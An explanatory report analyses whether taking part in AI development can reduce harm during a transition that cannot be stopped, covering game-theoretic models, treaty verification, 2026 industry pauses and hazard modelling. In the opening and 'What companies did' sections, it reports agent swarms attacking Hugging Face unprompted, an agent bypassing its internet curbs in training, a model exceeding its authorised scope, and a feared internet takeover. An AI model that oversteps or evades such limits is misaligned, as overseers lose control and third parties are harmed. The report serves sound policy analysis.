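# Whether a faster AI transition can be shaped to reduce harm when it cannot be slowed

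## What is the argument for shaping a transition that cannot be stopped?

The argument for shaping the AI transition leads some people who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous to help make it anyway. The transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to outperforming people in most of it. Those who accept the argument believe that this period is coming whatever they do, that it could go well or badly, and that careful people can do more to shape it by taking part. This report calls anyone who helps build, fund or release advanced AI a participant, whether a company, researcher, investor or government. Critics reply that every participant, however careful, brings the transition closer and makes it harder to stop.

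A person or company worried about AI can stay out of its development, oppose it, or take part and try to improve it. People with nearly the same fears have chosen differently. Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Two colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he wrote but stayed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, though he considers the risk from present models low. The other, Samuel Marks, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial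 pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors. A photograph in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) shows opponents in the streets of San Francisco with a banner reading "STOP THE AI RACE". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic after years of studying AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of Claude, the company's model.

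The choice is urgent because AI is advancing fast, and its developers say the pace has increased since the middle of 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's cofounders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027. Over the same summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked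 computers. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released. Most of this comes from companies describing themselves as they prepare to sell shares to the public, which is a reason for some caution. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* reports that Amjad Masad, whose software firm uses Anthropic's models, expects bottlenecks that will take years to clear.

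### The four premises

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The transition will happen whether or not I take part.
2. How much harm it does depends on how people carry it out.
3. By taking part I can change how they carry it out.
4. The speed I add costs less than the improvement I bring.

So I should take part.

Amodei defended nearly all of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and admitted there that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which is relevant to premise 4.

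Premises 1 and 4 can look inconsistent, but they are compatible because premise 1 is about whether the transition happens and premise 4 is about when. A company that can't stop the transition may still bring it forward by some months, which does harm if other people would have used those months to prepare. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 4, since someone can be right about the first three premises and still do net harm.

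The premises also don't establish the conclusion, because they compare taking part only with staying out and omit the option of opposing. Nothing above gives a gifted lawyer who could help pass a binding safety law a reason to take a job at an AI company instead. The conclusion "I should take part" needs a further premise, that taking part is better than the best alternative open to that person. Premise 1 supplies this only if it is strengthened to say that the transition will go ahead whatever anyone does, including campaigners and legislators. Coxon challenged this step in the resignation post that Financial Express quoted in *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), writing that rushing to solve alignment should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

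### What would have happened otherwise

The argument depends on what would have happened if the participant had stayed out. Suppose four friends want a lift home from a party, and Ana, who has had one glass of wine, offers to drive. If the person who would otherwise have driven has had five glasses, Ana has made the journey safer, even though a sober driver would be better still. If the friends would otherwise have caught the last train, she has made it less safe. Now suppose the other driver has had five glasses, but Ana's offer also gets everyone onto the road an hour earlier, while the fog is still thick. Then she has to weigh the risk of driving in fog against the risk of letting the other person drive later, and it isn't obvious which is greater.

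Ana can at least ask who else would have driven. Amodei claims that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company doesn't exist, but nobody can observe that world. History, experiments and models of competition can make his claim more or less likely, though no single observation will settle it, so the Mint columnist goes too far in calling the company's reasoning "unfalsifiable circular logic". Similarly, a researcher who joins a company should compare the effect with what the next person hired would have done there, and with what the researcher would have done elsewhere.

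### Bostrom's version of 2002

An early form of the argument appears in *Existential Risks*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom wrote that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is "probably impossible to prevent it ...". In a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, he argued, no ban will be completely enforced, at least for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may work well enough even if a few people evade it, but a single violation of a ban on nanobots, tiny machines that in his scenario copy themselves in the wild, could end humanity.

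He argued that people can still affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. He thought superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, was worth having early because it would help against other threats, and that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later "no matter what".

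Those lines state premises 1 and 2, but they make a narrower claim than the one people now tend to base on them. Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent such a technology permanently, but he accepted that people could slow one down, and slowing the dangerous ones is half of his recommendation. In the preceding section, he described states restricting advanced nanotechnology until defences were ready, using thorough monitoring and, against countries that refused, force. So a reader can accept everything he wrote about bans and still think that a delay of some years is achievable.

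Bostrom's exception for technologies that need large plants also matters, because frontier AI runs on very advanced chips. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) responded to Bostrom's passage by pointing to ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print such chips. The United States has already used that near-monopoly to restrict sales to China.

### Where the critics get off

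People who want a ban reject premise 1. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that US congressman Greg Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by saying that lawmakers must outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do it. Such critics needn't believe that a ban would be perfect. Nielsen observes that house locks won't stop a determined burglar, but people are still better off with them. He adds that public opposition seems to have made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that nobody developed them. If that's right, a technology's commercial potential isn't fixed, and Bostrom's conditional gives premise 1 less support than it appears to.

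*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet, raises a different doubt about premise 1. It rejects the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future, and it predicts that large economic and social effects will take decades. On this view, there is plenty to shape, but no sudden transition that people must rush to take part in.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regular, detailed commentary on the AI industry, questions premise 2. He grants that careless builders can make matters worse and that safeguards deal with most problems in today's systems. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he doubts that good operations and moderate caution will reduce the danger of superintelligence to an acceptable level. If careful and careless builders would both lose control of superintelligence, being careful would make no difference in the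 situation where it was supposed to matter most.

Others agree that how AI is built matters but deny that a worried insider can change it. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, who try to do the most good they can with their careers and money, often debate jobs at AI companies. One post there, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, argues that frontier companies select strongly against research that doesn't serve their push toward superintelligence. Even a test for dangerous capabilities can become a score that engineers try to raise to make a product more marketable.

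People who share the fear most often dispute premise 4. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommends some safety roles at frontier companies, but its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) says that the overwhelming majority of roles there probably accelerate progress, and calls this simple argument against joining very powerful. Its advisers also disagree with one another. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, one expert warns that "we are racing to the precipice", while another thinks that effective altruists worry too much about speeding up capabilities. Mowshowitz argues that a leading company that sets a good example draws its rivals toward better practices but also toward building faster, which isn't worth it if the practices still fall far short.

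Some people could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. 80,000 Hours mentions those who think it is never acceptable to speed up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. Coxon called the race a gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". A commentary carried by NDTV, *AI Could Kill All Humans*, argues that the decision to run the risk should be made more democratically. Showing that the gamble has good odds doesn't answer these critics, because they object to who gets to make that decision.

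### Four distinctions

Halting AI means no longer making more capable systems. Slowing it means making them less quickly, by any amount and for any reason. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei describes it as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators a chance to confirm that they have done so. One of his later proposals is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, use the word more narrowly, for slowing progress toward fully automated AI research. Because these terms differ, evidence against a halt may not apply to a 90-day wait. Amodei, for example, calls stopping infeasible but a slower pace necessary.

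Development makes AI systems more capable, and deployment puts them to use. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could go on using ChatGPT as before, and businesses and scientists could still find new uses for it. Slowing development therefore wouldn't take away the benefits of existing models, though it would delay whatever better models might bring. But company staff also deploy the newest model internally to write the code for the next one, so a rule about that use is in effect a rule about development.

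**Speed and direction.** Amodei summed up his view in 2025 as "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that people could change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and the details of how AI reaches society. Speed isn't on that list, though Bostrom's list began with the rate of development. Amodei's essay does suggest that democracies with a lead over their rivals might use part of it for safety research. By the autumn of 2026 he was arguing for slowing down as well as steering. The distinction between speed and direction matters for premise 4 because the same work can improve the direction and raise the speed, and a participant who counts only the better direction has left out a drawback.

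**One actor and all of them together.** A company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to win customers, investors and researchers, so each company may refuse to go first even if it would prefer a general slowdown. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to stop development if it could not control the risks. As The Straits Times reported in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), the company held that pausing alone would leave the field to less cautious rivals. That is an argument against one company slowing by itself, and it leaves open a limit that binds every company. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for the tools to make a deliberate slowdown possible. "It will happen without me" may be true of each company but false of all of them together, just as any one driver can truthfully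 say that the traffic jam would be there without her. Premise 1 is a much bolder claim for a government that can bind every company on its territory than for a single researcher, and for the government it rests mainly on what other governments would do.

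## Is slowing AI infeasible?

People who accept premise 1 often think that nobody could slow AI down even if they tried. One reason is how much money AI could make. *On Inevitability* (2026), which argues against this view, compares it to thinking that nobody will leave a trillion-dollar bill lying on the ground. Another reason is the number of builders. Amodei describes "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", and if one of them stops, the rest carry on. The United States and China are also rivals, and each fears what the other would do with a lead. Even if they agreed to slow down, each would want proof that the other was complying, which would be hard to get because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing.

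Katja Grace (2022) addressed these reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, when, in her experience, people worried about AI hardly discussed slowing it. She summarised a gloomy version by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which worried people mostly influence the United States and the most careful companies, so their efforts would hand the lead to someone more reckless. Grace wasn't sure that slowing AI was a good idea, but she thought the first guess should be "probably". She found it odd that people who hoped to design a safe superintelligence considered it too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

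### Technologies that people held back

Grace's first reply is that people restrain valuable technologies all the time. Her examples include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to recombine DNA organised a moratorium on their own work, followed by guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although by her figures the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. (That case also shows that restraint can be perfectly feasible and still do a great deal of harm.)

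She adds that economic pressure is often weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

This evidence is uneven. Grace offers the list as her own guesses, and several of the technologies on it flourished in one country while another held them back. France banned fracking, for example, but American companies kept doing it. Penicillin was delayed because hardly anyone was working on it, whereas many people are working on AI. The strongest example is human genetic modification. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided it without any explicit agreement, though Grace thinks it would make them more competitive, and someone in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. But a country loses little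 over the next ten years by not modifying its babies, while governments fear they would lose a great deal in that time without advanced AI.

So the history disproves the claim that people always build whatever is valuable as fast as they can. But it doesn't show whether two rival powers would both slow a technology they think will decide which of them is stronger.

Grace also describes a habit of treating any force greater than zero as unlimited. People treat a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all, and they call a rule worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. She admits that this diagnosis may be unfair, but it fits much of the talk about inevitability.

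### When racing is a mistake

Alexander's argument depends on the builders being in an arms race, which Grace doubts. In her simplest game, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does.

Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each player ten units. One player's expected results look like this:

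| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

A player who builds alone gives up one unit, then has an even chance of gaining or losing ten, for an average of −1. If both build, each gives up one unit and has an even chance of losing ten, for an average of −6. The best choice is now to copy the other player.

The same calculation works for any probability of destruction, p. Building alone yields 9 − 20p, so it beats holding back only if p is below 45 percent. If the other player is building anyway, joining in yields −1 − 10p against −10 for holding back, so joining in is better until p reaches 90 percent. Grace stresses that she made up these numbers, and the loss assigned to destruction looks far too small, since extinction is surely much worse than losing a contest. If destruction means a loss of 100 units instead of ten,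 the threshold for building alone falls from 45 percent to about 8 percent, but the threshold for joining in stays at 90 percent.

So when the danger is between 8 and 90 percent, both players would be glad to hold back together, but neither wants to hold back alone. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent would fall within this range. A government that puts the danger at 1 percent would be below it, and would race.

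In a more detailed model, Grace gives unaligned AI only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and assumes the rival puts everything into capabilities. The player still does best by putting everything into safety, because Grace assumes that half of that work also makes the rival safer. The result depends heavily on that assumed share. Grace claims only that in models like these it isn't obvious whether to speed up or slow down.

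### Could anyone check a deal?

If each side would slow down only if the other did too, a lot depends on whether each can see what the other is doing. Amodei once wrote that he didn't see how anyone could persuade China to stop, given how much economic and military value was at stake and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a deal. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a deal in which both sides slow down would be harder to enforce than the easiest arms-control treaties but still doable. In one version, each side destroys a large share of its computing power. Greenblatt thinks a reasonable American government would pursue such a deal, but he doesn't expect there to be the political will for it.

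The philosopher Toby Ord argued in the summer of 2026 that people give up on verification too soon, often after less than a day's thought. In his Cold War example, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their fleets of nuclear bombers, and someone eventually worked out that each side could saw its planes in half and leave the halves apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes would see them. Ord suggests that two countries today could destroy chips in matched numbers, inspect each other's sites or build chips that work only while they report their location.

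Chips are harder to count than bombers, though. Ord himself notes that nobody knows how many have been smuggled into China, so a country that watches a rival destroy 100,000 chips learns little about how many the rival has left. Software improves too, and Greenblatt warns that once AI does most AI research, progress may be so fast that even cutting computing power to a fifth or a tenth gains little time.

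Ord expects agreement to become easier as AI systems get more capable, because leaders will then be able to see the danger instead of extrapolating to it. That is plausible, but it means leaders may not be willing to act until little time is left. He also thinks an early deal on self-improving AI would be harder to reach than an eventual one against superintelligence.

### For whom, and by how much?

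*On Inevitability* proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Almost anything will happen within a million years, but that is no reason to do it now. Adding a timeframe gives people a claim they can debate, such as that superintelligence is "10-inevitable".

The longer a slowdown is meant to last, the more people it has to bind. A pause of a few weeks requires only one company's management. A delay of a year or two requires the leading companies to hold back together and the companies behind them not to catch up. A permanent halt would require every government to keep every future company below the limit, even as chips get cheaper and know-how spreads.

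Very few companies currently lead AI development. *On Inevitability* counts two at the frontier in practice, both in the same city, each spending enormous sums and hiring from the same small pool of people. The essay points out that even North Korea built a nuclear weapon, while only the United States and China are in the AI race. Alberto, who writes an AI newsletter, also thinks that two American companies dominate progress and that the others will struggle to catch up.

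This makes a delay of a year or two look much more feasible than a permanent halt, because following takes fewer resources than leading. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. These protections would matter less if followers had to repeat all of the leaders' work. A slowdown by the leaders alone can therefore last about as long as their lead, or less if someone steals their best model.

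The answer also depends on who is asking. The American government could bind both leading companies by law, and the main obstacle is that the president doesn't want to. That obstacle is political rather than technical, though people tend to call both kinds infeasible. A campaigner can try to persuade the president or help replace him, but an engineer deciding about a job next month has to take the policy more or less as given.

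### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI showed in 2026 that an AI company can pause training for weeks. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. By its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI's decision to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, became public on 28 September. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the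 model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

These steps differ in how much they slow AI development. Pausing training delays the next model. Shelving a release keeps a finished model from customers, but the developer can still learn from it and, unless it also restricts internal use, build with it. OpenAI took most of these steps in response to incidents, so they are better evidence that a company can stop after an incident than that it will hold back without one.

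Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November, it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a new model, until January. This was more unusual, because no incident had forced it. Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to other work, including alignment. It wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal a trained model. Gangwar adds in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

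In early December, the start date was still January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company may postpone it again if it isn't satisfied with its progress. The article also cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's shares were up 8 percent, at $99. Investors didn't flee, but one day's price so soon after the company listed isn't enough to establish why they were buying.

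Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The six-week delay is about a ninth of one year, and it applies to only one company's next model. It shows that a leading company can exercise some unilateral restraint, even while selling shares to the public, but not that a company could hold out for a year while its rivals kept going.

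### What they asked for

The companies' employees and leaders also asked for a slowdown that none of them could bring about alone. In the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it from their official accounts, and Fist and Khan note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The letter is good evidence that many of the people building frontier AI don't think its speed is fixed. But they asked for the ability to slow down later, which is much easier to support than slowing down now.

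On 12 September, Amodei published a three-step plan. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to give evaluators access too, while xAI founder Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right."

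That was quick, but Altman matched only the step that doesn't require a company to slow down. Amodei says that some of the coordination in his second step is "legally challenging" and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. So the companies do face a real obstacle here, but a legislature could remove it.

Amodei's essay of 30 November was mostly addressed to legislators. Common Dreams lists his five principles:

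- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or puts it to use internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- the possible 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model may help develop its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further

This rule would bind every company the law covers, and Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is at most about a quarter of the wait he would require of everyone, which gives a rough idea of how much longer a company is willing to wait when its rivals must wait too.

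Some members of Congress want to go further. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said that this "can't wait until 2027". At the start of December, Amodei's principles were still an outline, and the ban that Casar and Sanders want was still a bill.

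### What governments did

President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown in September. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he called for care about its "bad elements".

The Trump administration preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, it unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and an executive order. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

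The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will check that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

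None of these terms limits how fast anyone may build. The Accord shows that an administration hostile to regulation could get six competing companies to accept the same list of duties within weeks. An auditor already in place would also make a later speed limit easier to check. But agreeing to hire an auditor is a much smaller concession than agreeing to wait, so the signatures are weak evidence that the same companies would accept a delay.

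Talks between the US and China also set no limits on the speed of AI development. In late September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In Shenzhen, they reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Americans know of it because the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on television.

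China's response to pacing is ambiguous. Alberto quotes *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, which called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Yet Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). These positions are more compatible than they seem, because Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips, and a government can object to the chip restrictions but still want to coordinate on safety.

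The two countries were also in a dispute over chips that month. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes new American export curbs days before the summit, a Chinese threat of countermeasures, and talks that ended with a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The leaders' next chance to meet was the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Export controls are a way of slowing AI in one country, so Washington evidently believes that slowing a rival is feasible. But the controls also make a mutual slowdown harder to negotiate.

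### Does the belief make itself true?

If everyone thinks AI is unstoppable, they may make it so. *On Inevitability* describes how people who take the pressure to build AI as given end up adding to it. An executive concludes that the company must build superintelligence first and build it right. A security official concludes that the country must beat China. A safety researcher looks for a way to make superintelligence go well and never considers preventing it.

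Grace's game shows when this can happen. In the range where each player's best choice is to copy the other, both will build if they expect each other to build, and both will hold back if they expect restraint, so either expectation proves correct. But if only one player becomes hopeful and holds back, that player gets the worst result in the table, because the other still builds. People need to change their expectations together, and public commitments that outsiders can check are one way to do it.

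Some of the pressure doesn't depend on belief. Customers pay for better models because the models are useful to them now, and they would do so even if nobody had heard of superintelligence. The essay is right that human action, unlike sunrise, is not inevitable, but people can still predict it fairly well. Someone who predicts that frontier companies will keep building next year is very likely to be right, and the prediction hardly affects the outcome. The belief is harmful when people with power over the outcome hold it, and when they extend it from next year to forever.

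### Can the builders judge?

Many of the people who say a halt is impossible earn their living from AI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that, amid calls for pacing, Anthropic was preparing its share sale and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. A halt would have ruined both companies' plans.

The companies' self-interest isn't enough reason to dismiss what they say. Amodei is also asking for laws that would delay his own products, and some readers see even that as marketing or a way to shut out competitors. If we call every statement self-interested, whatever it supports, we learn nothing from the label. Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest, and that needing to satisfy investors doesn't stop him from caring about other things.

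A better reason for caution is that Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", and someone who doesn't want a thing to happen has little incentive to look hard for ways to do it. In the same passage he writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". So by his own account stopping is feasible for Anthropic, and his claim must be about everyone else. He also says that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. This is an argument that a pause would have been useless, and it leaves open whether one was possible.

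Motives other than money also bias judgments about whether AI can be slowed. Grace mentions that some researchers find the work too interesting to give up, some people hope AI will arrive in time to save their lives, and getting in the way of someone else's project is uncomfortable. Opponents of AI are tempted in the other direction, because a campaign to stop something depends on its members believing that it can be stopped.

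AI builders know some things that outsiders don't. Amodei is well placed to judge whether Anthropic can survive a six-week delay, and Altman whether OpenAI can. But a permanent halt, or even a shared two-year delay, depends mainly on what Xi would accept in a treaty and what Congress would pass after a serious accident, and neither man has special knowledge of those.

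## Does a faster transition mean more harm?

Premise 4 is that the speed a participant adds does less harm than the improvement prevents, so testing it requires an estimate of the harm from added speed. The harm from losing a month depends on what people would have done with that month and on how dangerous AI already is by then.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished two kinds of danger. State hazard is danger that builds up with each month spent at a capability level, because a model in use has another chance to do something terrible every day. Step hazard is danger that comes with each advance to a new level, because nobody knows yet how the new model will behave. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares them to the dangers of climbing a mountain. Cold and thin air make every night in a high camp dangerous, so a slow climber, who spends more nights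 there, is in more danger. The risk of a fall depends on how far the climber goes, not how long the climb takes. The benefit of climbing slowly is that the body has time to adjust to the altitude, and the counterpart of that adjustment in AI is safety research.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes the danger at any moment as:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

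- λ is the hazard rate: the chance per month that catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.
- F is capability. It runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- h(F) is the state hazard per month of a model with capability F.
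- k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and dF/dt is how fast capability is rising. Multiplied together, they give the step hazard per month.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. The factor e^(−S) shrinks both hazards equally, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves them.

Adding up the hazard λ over time gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

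Suppose safety researchers learn nothing, so S stays at zero. A developer that moves at half speed spends twice as many months at each level and so faces twice the state hazard. Its monthly step hazard halves but lasts twice as long, so its total step hazard is unchanged. Slowing down therefore increases the combined hazard.

If researchers do learn, the developer reaches every later level with more protection. For a short pause, after which the developer carries on exactly as it would have done, Gan gets:

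value of a month = m·A − w

Here m is the amount a month of research adds to S, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model for another month. When m is zero, the value is −w.

In Gan's scenario, getting from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to S, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The first model is nearly harmless, with a w of about 0.002. A month of pause at the start therefore reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117 (0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002).

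The value falls as development goes on, and just before month 16 it turns negative. By then the current model is dangerous in itself, and less hazard lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce. The exact date depends on what the developer does with its computers during the pause:

| During the pause | Hazard saved by a month at the start | When pausing stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research continues as usual | 0.117 | month 15.9 |
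| Capability researchers' computing power goes to safety | 0.255 | month 16.7 |
| All computing power serves customers | 0.057 | month 14.8 |

Gan reports all of these values except 0.057, which follows from his formula. Some learning continues even in the last row, because he assumes that a developer learns about safety just by watching its models in use.

A developer can also slow down without stopping. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same hazard formula to racing companies. Cutting capability research from 50 to 25 percent of computing power stretches the 18 months to about 22. Near full speed, a month added this way lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.083. If safety knowledge doesn't grow, slowing adds hazard at any level of research.

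### How far to trust these numbers

Nobody has measured the inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they aren't estimates.

The 0.086 has a further problem. In the same worked example, Gan supposes that a strict safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces exactly this reduction. The 0.117 is therefore the forecasters' opinion about delay converted into a monthly rate, so it can't also be evidence that they are right.

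Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger much lower, at 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed probability is 10 percent and nothing else in the scenario changes, a month at the start saves about 0.009 instead of 0.117.

The claim that an early month helps at all is more robust. The first model does so little harm that an early month would still break even if safety research were about one-fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. But this depends on lessons from the first model remaining fully useful for much stronger ones. When Gan instead assumed that half the knowledge fades and research productivity triples as models improve, the best time to start a year-long pause moved from month 0 to month 9.2. Pausing immediately still cut the probability by 44.8 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for starting at the best time.

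The claim that a month of delay late in the transition increases harm is weaker. Gan stops counting hazard when F reaches 1, which assumes that an AI that surpasses every expert and is still under control would keep its successors safe. If the danger continues after that point, knowledge gained in the last few weeks before it keeps reducing the danger afterward, so a late delay can reduce total harm. Gan's result therefore doesn't establish that it is wise to hurry after month 16.

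### How speed could reduce harm

One argument for speed is that AI isn't the only danger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, which suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", already able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth may therefore raise the danger in the short run but improve the chance of long-term survival, because it gets people through this period sooner.

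A 2026 version by Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell separates risk that accrues with time (state hazard) from risk that accrues with progress (step hazard). If all the danger is state hazard, doubling the speed halves the total risk. If it is all step hazard, and the rate of risk rises in proportion to speed, the total is the same at any speed. Slowing down doesn't help in either case unless people use the time to make themselves safer.

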